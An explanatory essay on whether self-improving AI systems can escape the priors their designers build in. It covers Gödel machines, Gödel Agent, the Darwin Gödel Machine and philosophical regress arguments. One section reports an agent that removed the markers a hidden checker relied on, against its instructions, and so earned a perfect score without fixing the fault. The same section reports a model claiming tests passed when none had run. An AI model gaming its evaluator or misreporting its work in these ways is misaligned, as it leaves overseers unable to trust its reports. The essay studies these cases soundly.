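# Whether self-improving AI systems can escape the priors fixed by their designers

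## What designers fix before a system improves itself

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes parts of itself and keeps the changes that score better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, made self-improvement practical because they can read a program, including the one that calls them, and write a plausible change to it.

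AI companies now use these models to help build the next ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with coding, though it considered that figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic, which commissioned the assessment, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

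People write the first version of every self-improving system, pick the model, and decide what will count as better. A designer's prior is any such choice that is made before the system starts to improve itself and favours some outcomes over others. Researchers disagree about whether a system that rewrites itself can escape its designers' priors. The answer matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because a prior that a system cannot escape limits what the system can become, and may also be the only thing that holds it to human aims.

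### One turn of the loop

For example, a programmer writes a coding agent, which is a foundation model inside a program that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. Researchers call this program the scaffold, or harness. The programmer also collects 50 programming tasks, each with tests that show whether a solution works.

The agent first attempts all 50 tasks and solves, say, 10. It then receives its own source code, the logs of its failures, and an instruction to improve the code. The agent finds that it rewrites a whole file whenever it needs to change one line, so it writes a tool that replaces single lines. This second version of the agent attempts the same 50 tasks and solves 14, so the loop keeps it and starts the next round from it. If it had solved only six, the loop would have discarded or archived it and gone back to the old version. Since the new version also does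 the next round of editing, getting better at coding may make the agent better at improving itself.

The objective is what the programmer wants, here a better coding agent. The evaluator is what scores each version, here the 50 tasks and their tests, and it is only a proxy for the objective. Feedback is the information the system receives about its results, which can be a bare number or the full logs. The selection rule determines from the scores which versions survive or serve as the basis for new ones. The improvement procedure is the part that proposes changes, and a system that can rewrite this part too is self-referential.

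In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say that a system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself, with "better" defined by some evaluator. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds the condition that the agent must retain the change and use it again. Under this condition, a model that only rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has not improved itself.

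The example is close to a real experiment. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent edit its own Python code and tested every version on, among other things, a fixed random set of 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Over 15 rounds, the share it solved rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The rise was uneven, with version 13 falling to 27% before version 14 reached 53%. Under the selection rule, the agent builds on the best version so far rather than the latest, so one bad edit need not weaken later versions.

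Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept every version that ran and could still edit code. They picked parents at random, favoring versions that scored well and had few offspring. In one run, the versions from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their line of descent led to a version that beat all its predecessors. A rule that always builds on the top scorer would have abandoned that line after the first drop in score.

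### What people have to supply

Neither experiment could start until people had supplied eight things.

| What people supply | Robeyns and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (SWE-bench run) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language and hardware | Python; the models run on their providers' servers | Python in a sealed-off environment; the model runs on its provider's servers |
| Starting program | An agent with file and command tools, three sub-agents and an overseer model | An agent with two tools, one for commands and one for files |
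| Foundation model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for hard reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Objective | Better coding, at less cost and in less time | Better coding |
| Task data | 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 from LiveCodeBench, two home-made sets | Up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Evaluator | Benchmark scores combined with cost and time | Tests in stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks |
| Selection rule | Build on the best version so far | Sample parents by score and number of offspring |
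| Budget | 15 rounds, about $7,000 | 80 rounds, about two weeks |

Every row tilts the outcome, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. Robeyns and colleagues scored each version with a formula:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Here the score runs from 0 to 1, and neither the cost term nor the time term can fall below zero. An agent that runs out of time gets half of U. Under these weights, an agent that solves every problem but spends $10 and just under 300 seconds on each earns 0.5. An agent that gives up at once, solving nothing and spending nothing, also earns 0.5, even though nobody would want it.

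No such agent took over the experiment, but the weights and the time limit did affect the results. Robeyns and colleagues report that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost, and that the five-minute limit may have held the first scores below what the underlying model could do. So some of the climb from 17% to 53% probably came from the agent learning to finish within five minutes. With a one-hour limit, the same loop might have improved other things.

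The evaluator looks like the best row to leave out, since running every version on every task is slow and expensive. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried leaving it out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, makes several separate edits to the same parent, reads the resulting code, and merges the compatible edits into one new version. It uses no task scores in this loop. When the team tested the agent afterwards on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, its score had risen from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same tasks.

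That is a strong result for a loop without task scores, but the loop still depended on human judgement. Fixed checks rejected any version that would not compile, load or run properly, and performance collapsed when the team removed the checks. The team also wrote the merging prompt, which they used to instruct the model to sort edits into complementary, redundant, conflicting, incomplete and needlessly complex ones. The prompt therefore included a preference that would normally be part of the evaluator.

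In older systems, the evaluator could be a person. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

Designers still fix nearly as much when a system edits its model rather than its scaffold. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model changed some of its 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. People supplied the graded practice problems and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off, and they capped the number of test runs at 20. Every session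 also began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

### Three meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability given to a belief before new evidence is used to revise it. Suppose the programmer thinks, before any test, that one proposed edit in five is a real improvement. Suppose also that a real improvement raises the score nine times in ten, and that a useless edit raises it by luck three times in ten. When the score goes up, the probability that the edit is a real improvement becomes (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. If the programmer had started with a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero whatever the tests showed.

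In machine learning, "prior" often means inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. If two versions of the coding agent solve the same 41 of the 50 tasks but would handle the next task differently, their scores give no basis for choosing between them. If the loop favours the shorter program, or the one that looks more like the model's training code, that preference is an inductive bias. It need not be a probability, and nobody need have written it down. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists where inductive bias can be found: the data-gathering method, the objective, the range of candidate solutions, the optimisation method, and the criteria for judging results.

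The sources of inductive bias overlap heavily with the things people supply, which is one reason people confuse inductive bias with the designer's prior in debate. An agent's designers choose its foundation model, for example, but they don't select each of the model's coding habits, which are also an inductive bias. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes to "eliminate the human design prior", meaning designers' choices, but its algorithm still takes a goal, a scoring function and an initial policy as inputs.

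The dispute over self-improving systems is mostly about designers' choices, but both sides borrow arguments from the other two meanings of "prior". One argument, from Bayesian statistics, is that nobody can revise beliefs without having some to begin with. Another, from learning theory, is that no learner can go beyond its data without preferring some generalisations to others. These arguments do not settle whether the particular assumptions a team built in must last, because a system that always needs some assumptions might still eventually discard every choice its designers made.

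### Three questions inside "escape"

Saying that a system has escaped a prior can mean that it can change the relevant component, that the result no longer depends on what the designer chose, or that the result differs from what the designer intended. The same coding agent can meet some of these definitions but not others.

In both experiments, the first agent's file-editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, and the system replaced it with more precise tools. The tool was open to change, and the original design seems to have left little trace. Both teams used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the editing, which may explain why the systems arrived at the same remedy. In each case, the system escaped a prior by making the kind of improvement its designers wanted.

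A component may continue to influence a system even if the system can change it. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues could rewrite any of its code, but its later ideas were often variations on its first ones. A run that began by fixating on caching open files tended to keep producing poor suggestions. The agent came up with those first ideas itself, so this is not direct evidence about the designers' choices. But if early ideas have such a lasting influence, the program that the agent started from probably does too, even after the agent has replaced every line of it.

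The largest gap is between what the designers chose and what they meant. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on a fault in the underlying model, which in long sessions sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without having used the tool. For instance, it might write that all tests had passed when it had run none. To catch this, the team had the agent's code insert markers whenever it actually used a tool. A checking program, hidden from the agent while it modified itself, searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

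One version scored the maximum of 2.0 after two modifications, but it had not fixed the fault. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checker had nothing to detect. Another version scored 1.67 and did reduce the fault, partly by stripping invented tool calls from the output. Selecting on score alone would therefore favor the first version.

The system never changed the evaluator, and the perfect score depended entirely on how the designers had built the evaluator, so by those two standards nothing had escaped. But the result was far from what the designers intended. Zhang and colleagues warn that where benchmarks leave out properties people care about, such a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Much would depend on what that part includes, because in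 their own case the agent could not change the checker but could change the markers it relied on.

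## The case that self-rewriting systems are free of design limits

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the checker that scored them. Some researchers want to go further and let a system edit every part of its software. In their view, a design choice limits a system only while the system cannot revise it. A self-referential system that can revise all its code would end up limited by logic and computing power rather than by what its designers thought of.

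### A machine that must prove its rewrites worthwhile

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most exact form of this view. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine has a single life of T steps and receives rewards from its environment along the way. Its starting software, p, does two jobs side by side. One part acts in the world, and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for better software. The usual goal is to maximise the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

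u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here u is the utility function, s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the average over the ways the environment may respond. Designers can substitute any other goal they can express formally, such as doing as well as possible in the worst case.

The machine needs premises to prove anything about its own future, and its designers supply them as axioms in p. These axioms describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the reward or penalty for each event, how the environment may behave, the initial contents of memory, and the definition of u. Others cover arithmetic and probability. The assumptions about the environment can be weak, such as that some unknown computer program generates it, or strong enough to predict every event.

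The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record something it has read in memory, but it has no instruction that would let it insert a false step. It also writes a candidate replacement for p, called switchprog. The machine runs switchprog only if the proof ends in a statement of this form, the target theorem:

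u(switch to switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁)

The machine then confirms that t₁ has not passed and transfers control to switchprog, which can overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher. The only parts of the machine it cannot overwrite are the few that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input channel.

The right-hand side of the target theorem matters most, because "keep running p" includes every better program that p would find later. Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 hours and earns one point an hour. It has found a program that would earn two points an hour, but installing it takes 10 hours, during which the machine earns nothing. Another 100 hours of proof search would turn up a program that earns three points an hour and takes just as long to install. Waiting for the second program is worth 100 + 890 × 3 = 2,770 points.

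If the two-point program deletes the proof searcher, switching to it earns 990 × 2 = 1,980 points, so no target theorem exists and the machine does not switch. If the program keeps the searcher, the machine can switch now and still find the better program after another 100 hours. That earns 100 × 2 + 880 × 3 = 2,840 points, so the switch is worthwhile. The machine only has to prove which total is larger, not calculate the totals.

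### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises the example. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. This is because keeping the current program includes continuing to search for alternatives, so a proof that switching has higher utility than keeping the program also proves that switching has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the search would find.

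The same test applies when the machine rewrites its own proof searcher, so designers don't need to build a second program to improve the searcher, a third to improve the second, and so on. Schmidhuber contrasts the machine with two earlier methods by Marcus Hutter, whose proof searchers cannot change. Those methods are optimal only if one ignores constant factors, which typically slow them down by a factor of far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could remove such a slowdown if it could prove that doing so was useful.

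This is the strongest theoretical argument that self-reference frees a system from its design, because it concerns a limit that designers built in and that only a self-referential system could remove. But "globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, since the theorem only compares a switch with what this proof searcher, using these axioms, would otherwise go on to find. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a target theorem, that the new program is the best one possible, or that the axioms are true. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can make a rewrite that is provably good under those axioms but harmful in practice.

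Gödel's results also imply that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove and, in practice, every one it cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply is only partly convincing, because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes when tests suggest they work.

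A related objection uses Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the relation between an agent and a proposed change to it. It concludes that self-reference creates a failure that better proxies for improvement cannot fix, and that only restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can. Schmidhuber had already answered the objection from Rice's theorem. He argued that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events and can ignore any change whose value is undecidable. Both positions allow sound self-improvement within bounds, and Schmidhuber accepts that such a machine will miss some improvements.

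*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds another limit. As long as the resources available to an agent stay fixed, a single procedure can simulate everything the agent does, including its edits to its own improver. These edits may produce answers sooner but do not make new answers computable. A defender of the Gödel machine can accept this limit, because Schmidhuber claims freedom from human design but explicitly exempts the limits of computability.

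The harder question for this view is how much the original design still affects what the machine can prove. The proof searcher has to try some techniques before others, so it starts with a probability for each. In one simple scheme, a technique of l instructions, written in a language with K possible instructions, has probability K^(−l). If K is 10, a technique of three instructions gets about a thousandth of the search time, and one of nine instructions gets about a billionth. Whoever designs the language therefore decides which proofs are easy to find. The machine can replace this scheme, but only after using it to prove that the replacement is better.

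The machine can edit its axioms in a similarly restricted way. In Schmidhuber's example, it replaces or extends them with theorems they imply, which speeds up later proofs but adds no new assumptions. It can also gain new facts through observation by turning what it reads in memory, including its inputs, into theorems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a self-improvement program that is equivalent to the Gödel machine but stricter, because its axioms and utility function come from outside as read-only data.

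Schmidhuber closes his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add to the axioms "as initial bias", so that a practical machine would not have to prove them from scratch. So even he expected a practical version to need more help from its designers. In a later survey, Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call the machine the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement and mention a 2012 effort to implement one.

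### The record of hand-built knowledge

Supporters can also point to cases where search or learning from data beat methods built on designers' knowledge. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds the same pattern across 70 years of AI research. It was repeated in Go about 20 years after chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

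Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and search and learning improve with more computation, whereas knowledge that people program in helps at first but later gets in the way. He advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applied this reasoning to machine learning methods themselves. The title stands for "AI-generating algorithms", which start simple and learn to produce general AI with as little hand design as possible. In Clune's history of computer vision, people first programmed whole systems, then designed features and let a learner combine them, and from about 2012 let the learner do everything. He expected the design of learning methods to be automated in the same way. By 2019, automated search had found network designs that set records on CIFAR and ImageNet,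 two image benchmarks that human experts had worked on for years.

Clune's programme has three parts: searching for network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. His main evidence that it can work is that Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no goal of producing intelligence, produced the human mind. Clune thought this approach was more likely than hand engineering to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He also expected it to produce a much wider range of minds, because human imagination and scientific understanding would not limit the result.

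Clune considered generating environments the hardest part, and his own work on it shows how a design limit can return. POET, an algorithm he built with colleagues, generates obstacle courses for simulated robots. It copies a course, changes it slightly, and keeps the new one if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. The courses become harder and more varied, and robots trained on one course are sometimes the best starting point for another. But POET can vary only the features its designers included, such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it will never produce a door or a game of chess.

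Clune's remedy was to have a neural network generate the environments, since the right kind of network can in principle represent any environment. He warned that the space of environments might be too large to search, and suggested that researchers might want to restore some prior knowledge, for example by confining the environments to a simulator with real-world physics. He also left open what the generator should be rewarded for, and conceded that researchers may have to choose the "materials" networks are made of, although he thought search would probably take over that choice too.

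The record therefore supports a limited version of the view. Knowledge that people build in by hand often does become unnecessary, and each generation of methods has automated something that the previous one left to people. But Sutton selected his cases rather than sampling them systematically, and he notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. People also still defined success in all his cases, whether as checkmate, a correct transcript or the right label for a photograph. Clune himself points out that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer, but an algorithm that people write has designers, whose choices may still shape what it produces.

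### Replacing proof with trial and error

Gödel Agent (2024) is the best-known attempt to put full self-reference into practice. Its main rival, Meta Agent Search (2024), which Clune helped to build, uses a meta agent that writes new agents but does not itself change. Yin and colleagues designed Gödel Agent to remove that restriction, and with it the "human design prior". They dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and let a foundation model decide what to change, guided by test scores.

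They distinguish three classes of agent. A hand-designed agent always solves problems in the same way, whatever feedback it gets. Its policy, written π, never changes. A "meta-learning optimized" agent, such as one that Meta Agent Search produces, changes its policy by a fixed procedure:

π' = I(π, r), where r = U(Env, π)

In this formula, I is the improvement procedure and π' is the next version of the policy. The scoring function U takes the environment, for instance a set of maths problems with known answers, together with the current policy, and returns the feedback r. A self-referential agent changes its improvement procedure as well:

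(π', I') = I(π, I, r, g)

Here g is the goal, stated in words, and I' is the next version of the improvement procedure.

Gödel Agent rewrites itself in Python, which lets a running program replace its own functions in memory. At each step, the foundation model can read the agent's code, test the current policy, rewrite any of the code, or start another round. Yin and colleagues also supplied four extra tools for thinking before acting, handling errors, running code and calling a language model.

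The team tested the agent on four benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (maths problems in several languages), MMLU (questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). On each benchmark they ran six separate cycles of up to 30 iterations, starting from chain of thought, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. The agent used a small validation set to improve itself, and they then tested its best policy on other questions. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, except in an unconstrained version of the agent.

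| Agent | DROP (F1 score) | MGSM (%) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, the starting policy | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Best hand-designed agent on each benchmark | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, unconstrained | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

On MGSM, Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search by 10.8 points, more than the margins of error of about 3.5 points each. On the other three benchmarks, the margins overlap. A full 30-iteration run of Gödel Agent cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Luck does not explain Gödel Agent's improvement on MGSM, because 30 independent attempts by GPT-4o with the starting prompt all scored around 30%.

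These results date from 2024. Later systems include the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* (2026). Gödel Agent is still a useful test case because Yin and colleagues made a strong claim for it and published the evidence needed to check it.

### Where Gödel Agent's gains came from

In Yin and colleagues' equations, the policy and the improvement procedure are updated to π' and I', but the goal g and the scoring function U, which people supplied, stay fixed. The researchers also didn't let the agent retrain its foundation model, leaving that for future work.

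The comparison with Meta Agent Search does not isolate the benefit of an editable improvement procedure either. Yin and colleagues took the rival's scores from its own paper, and the two systems differ in more than whether I can change. A cleaner test would run Gödel Agent with I frozen and everything else the same. The team instead removed the extra tools one at a time and measured accuracy on MGSM:

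| Tool removed | Accuracy on MGSM (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | – |
| Thinking before acting | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| Error handling | 49.4 | 14.8 |
| Running code | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Calling a language model | 60.4 | 3.8 |

When either of the first two tools was removed, the agent scored slightly below the 53.4% of Meta Agent Search, so its advantage on the one benchmark where it clearly won depended on parts that people had written. Removing either of the last two tools lowered the score less, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the agent's ability to write those tools itself. In principle it could have written an error handler too, but it did not make up for the missing one within its budget of 30 iterations.

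The goal prompt that started the agent also contained a good deal of human knowledge. It told the agent to explore techniques such as debate between models, step-back abstraction (starting from general principles) and assigning roles. All three are among the hand-designed agents in the comparison, although the prompt does not mention the test tasks and Yin and colleagues say it has nothing to do with them. The best policy the agent found for DROP gives the same question to several roles, such as a "historical context analyst", and takes the most common answer.

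Its best policy for MGSM is just as familiar. It prompts GPT-3.5 for five answers, with instructions to verify each step and return a whole number, and picks the most frequent answer. This is an established technique called self-consistency, which scored only 28.2% on MGSM as a hand-designed agent. The policy's higher score of 64.2% must come from the extra instructions, from details such as the output format, or from differences between the two papers' set-ups. In any of these cases, the agent had refined a human design. It also relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write the changes that GPT-3.5 carried out.

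The unconstrained version has by far the highest scores, including 90.6% on MGSM. Yin and colleagues attribute these mainly to the agent choosing, on some tasks, to send questions to more powerful models such as GPT-4o. The agent abandoned the weaker model it had started with, which can be seen as an escape, but most of the extra ability came from a model that other people had already trained, and the goal prompt had encouraged the agent to seek outside help.

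An agent that is free to edit its improvement procedure can also make itself worse, which Schmidhuber's requirement of proof would prevent if the axioms were true. In 100 trials on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse policy than the one they started from. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

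### Two results on the Game of 24

The best evidence for the view comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Gödel Agent first asked a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this method, it deleted the method and wrote an ordinary search program that tries the possible combinations, and accuracy rose to 100%.

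Yet Yin and colleagues also report that, on the same game, the agent did not outperform Tree of Thought, a hand-designed method in which a language model explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. This result and the perfect score come from different runs. For the comparison with Tree of Thought, the team started the agent from methods of varying quality. Weak starting methods left more room for improvement and led to larger gains, but not enough to surpass Tree of Thought. In several runs on the game, the agent kept refining its use of the language model, for example by adding code to check the answers, and never switched to search.

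The puzzle is also unusually well suited to search. There are at most 9,216 ways to combine four numbers two at a time with four operations, so a program can quickly try them all and find any solution that exists. The agent had to recognise that the task no longer needed a language model, which was a real departure from its starting design. Exhaustive search is a standard technique that its foundation model could already program, so the agent did not have to invent anything. The two results are therefore compatible, because the agent could replace its designers' method with another known one but did not devise a better way of using a language model than people had.

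Yin and colleagues write that current models make it hard for their agent to surpass the best existing algorithms. They expect stronger models to change this and eventually let agents exceed the limits of human design. In the meantime, the first improvement they propose is to "utilize human priors" to design better optimisation modules.

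## The argument that every change relies on a rule already in place

People supplied Gödel Agent's scoring function and the Gödel machine's axioms. According to a general argument, every self-improving system must likewise start with some rule that it did not choose:

1. A system adopts a change only if the change passes some criterion.
2. The system either started with that criterion or adopted it earlier, and adopting it earlier required another criterion.
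3. A system that has run for a finite time has adopted finitely many criteria, so the chain has a beginning.
4. Therefore the system started with at least one criterion that it did not adopt.

A criterion here is an evaluator together with a selection rule, such as "keep the version that solves more of the 50 tasks". The chain of criteria cannot loop back on itself, because a criterion cannot approve anything before it is in use. A system that tosses a coin over each edit still follows the rule "accept on heads", which it had to get from somewhere. A hardware fault could alter the code without any criterion, but then the system would not have adopted the change.

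The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny. The dispute is mostly about how much it proves.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to expect more. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that learns.

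Turing proposed writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. An experimenter would see how well one child program learned, then try another. This would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. One type of child program would become more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward, and less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment. Its builders would have to supply this response, because without it a reward could not teach the program anything.

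Turing also saw a paradox in the idea of a learning machine. Learning is supposed to change the machine's rules, but its complete rules of operation already describe how it will react to any possible history, so they cannot change. He accepted that the complete rules never change, and explained that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws are passed and repealed.

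### Why some rules have to run

It might seem that a system could avoid depending on any given rule if its designers wrote all its rules down as data, which it could then inspect and revise. Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, wrote a short dialogue that shows what would go wrong. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
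- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook with 1,001 steps, and there are several million to go. The Tortoise treats each rule Achilles offers for drawing the conclusion as another premise, and premises alone are not enough to draw a conclusion.

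In the blog post *Created Already In Motion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calls the missing ingredient a "dynamic", meaning something a system does, as opposed to data it stores. The Tortoise needs the dynamic of adding Y to his beliefs whenever he believes both X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so no argument will persuade it.

Yudkowsky applies the same point to self-modification. Proving to a mind that a different design would be better by the mind's own standards will change nothing unless the mind already tends to replace its source code with code it believes to be better. Turing had given his learning machine a similar rule. The machine could derive an order to do its homework from "Everything that teacher says is true" and the teacher's statement "Do your homework now". But it would start the homework only because its builders had made it act on any order it classed as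 well established.

A reader named Ari objected that a dynamic would need a second dynamic to make the mind run it, then a third, and so on. A reply in the comments was that a dynamic is a process that acts, not a statement. For example, a computer's processor executes the next instruction because of how its circuits work, without needing a further instruction to do so, and the regress therefore ends in a physical process.

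Having to start from some rule does not make that rule a good one, as another reader pointed out. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, 2008) advises people to use the minds they have to examine even their principles of reasoning. If a principle fails, they should change it and look again using the improved one.

This works only if a bad principle can fail its own test. Yudkowsky imagines minds that believe the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their rule is a reason to expect it to work next time. A self-improving system that judges its criterion by that same criterion could likewise keep a bad one indefinitely. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would quickly have eliminated such brains, but natural selection is a test imposed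 from outside the mind.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

*The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), by the philosopher Galen Strawson, applies a similar regress to people. Its "Basic Argument" starts from the claim that people act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be truly responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for how they are, which means they must have chosen to be that way. But a reasoned choice requires principles of choice, such as values and preferences, which Strawson calls P1. To be responsible for P1, people must have chosen P1 according to earlier principles, P2, and so on. Since nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

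Strawson argues that random events do not make people responsible for how they are, because people are not responsible for random events either. He accepts that people can change themselves, as when a man with a bad temper trains himself to stay calm. But in his view, both the man's wish to change and his success depend on how he already was, and ultimately on heredity and early experience.

If the argument is sound, a self-improving system cannot be the ultimate source of its own criteria. But Strawson's conclusion is about whether people deserve credit or blame, and it doesn't limit how much they can change. Showing that a system must stay close to its original design requires a different argument.

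### What the argument leaves open

The regress argument shows that a system's changes began with a rule already in place, but not that the rule survives, that another rule would have led to a different outcome, or that the designer foresaw the outcome.

Turing's remark that the complete rules never change does not imply that some part of the machine must last. A program could have a single instruction, to replace itself tomorrow with whatever program its users vote for. The day after tomorrow, none of the original code would remain. The complete rules would still hold, because they are a description of everything the machine would do in every possible history, including deleting its first program.

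A small example shows when the outcome depends on the designer's choices. A program occupies one of the integers from 0 to 10, and each integer has a score. At each step, the program looks at the integers on either side and moves to the higher-scoring one if it beats its current score. It stops when neither neighbour scores higher. This method is called hill climbing. The designer chooses the starting point and one of these two scoring functions:

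| Integer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, one peak | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Score, two peaks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

If there is only one peak, at 7, the program ends at 7 wherever it starts. It needs seven moves from 0 and three from 10, but someone who saw only the result could not tell which start the designer had chosen.

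With two peaks, at 2 and 8, and a valley at 5, where a program finishes depends on where it starts. Programs that start from 0 to 4 finish at 2, with a score of 6, and those that start from 5 to 10 finish at 8, with a score of 9. A program at 2 never reaches the higher peak, because the first step towards it would lower its score. The regress argument holds equally well in both cases, so it cannot show which case a real system resembles.

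The scoring function still applies in both cases. If the designer moves the single peak from 7 to 4, every starting point leads to 4. A starting point can therefore lose all its influence while the scoring function still determines the result.

Now suppose the program can also change how it searches. When it gets stuck, it checks integers up to five places away and moves to the best one if it scores higher. From 2 it can now jump to 7, which scores 7, and then climb to 8. All 11 starts now end at 8, so the starting point no longer affects the result. But the designer supplied the rule for widening the search, and the scoring function still determines which integer is best.

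Supplying a rule also doesn't mean knowing its consequences. Turing said that machines often surprised him. He thought people who denied that machines could do this falsely assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a 16-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. This shows only that the program was hard to predict from its outputs, since Turing could read the code. But he expected that teachers of learning machines would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside them.

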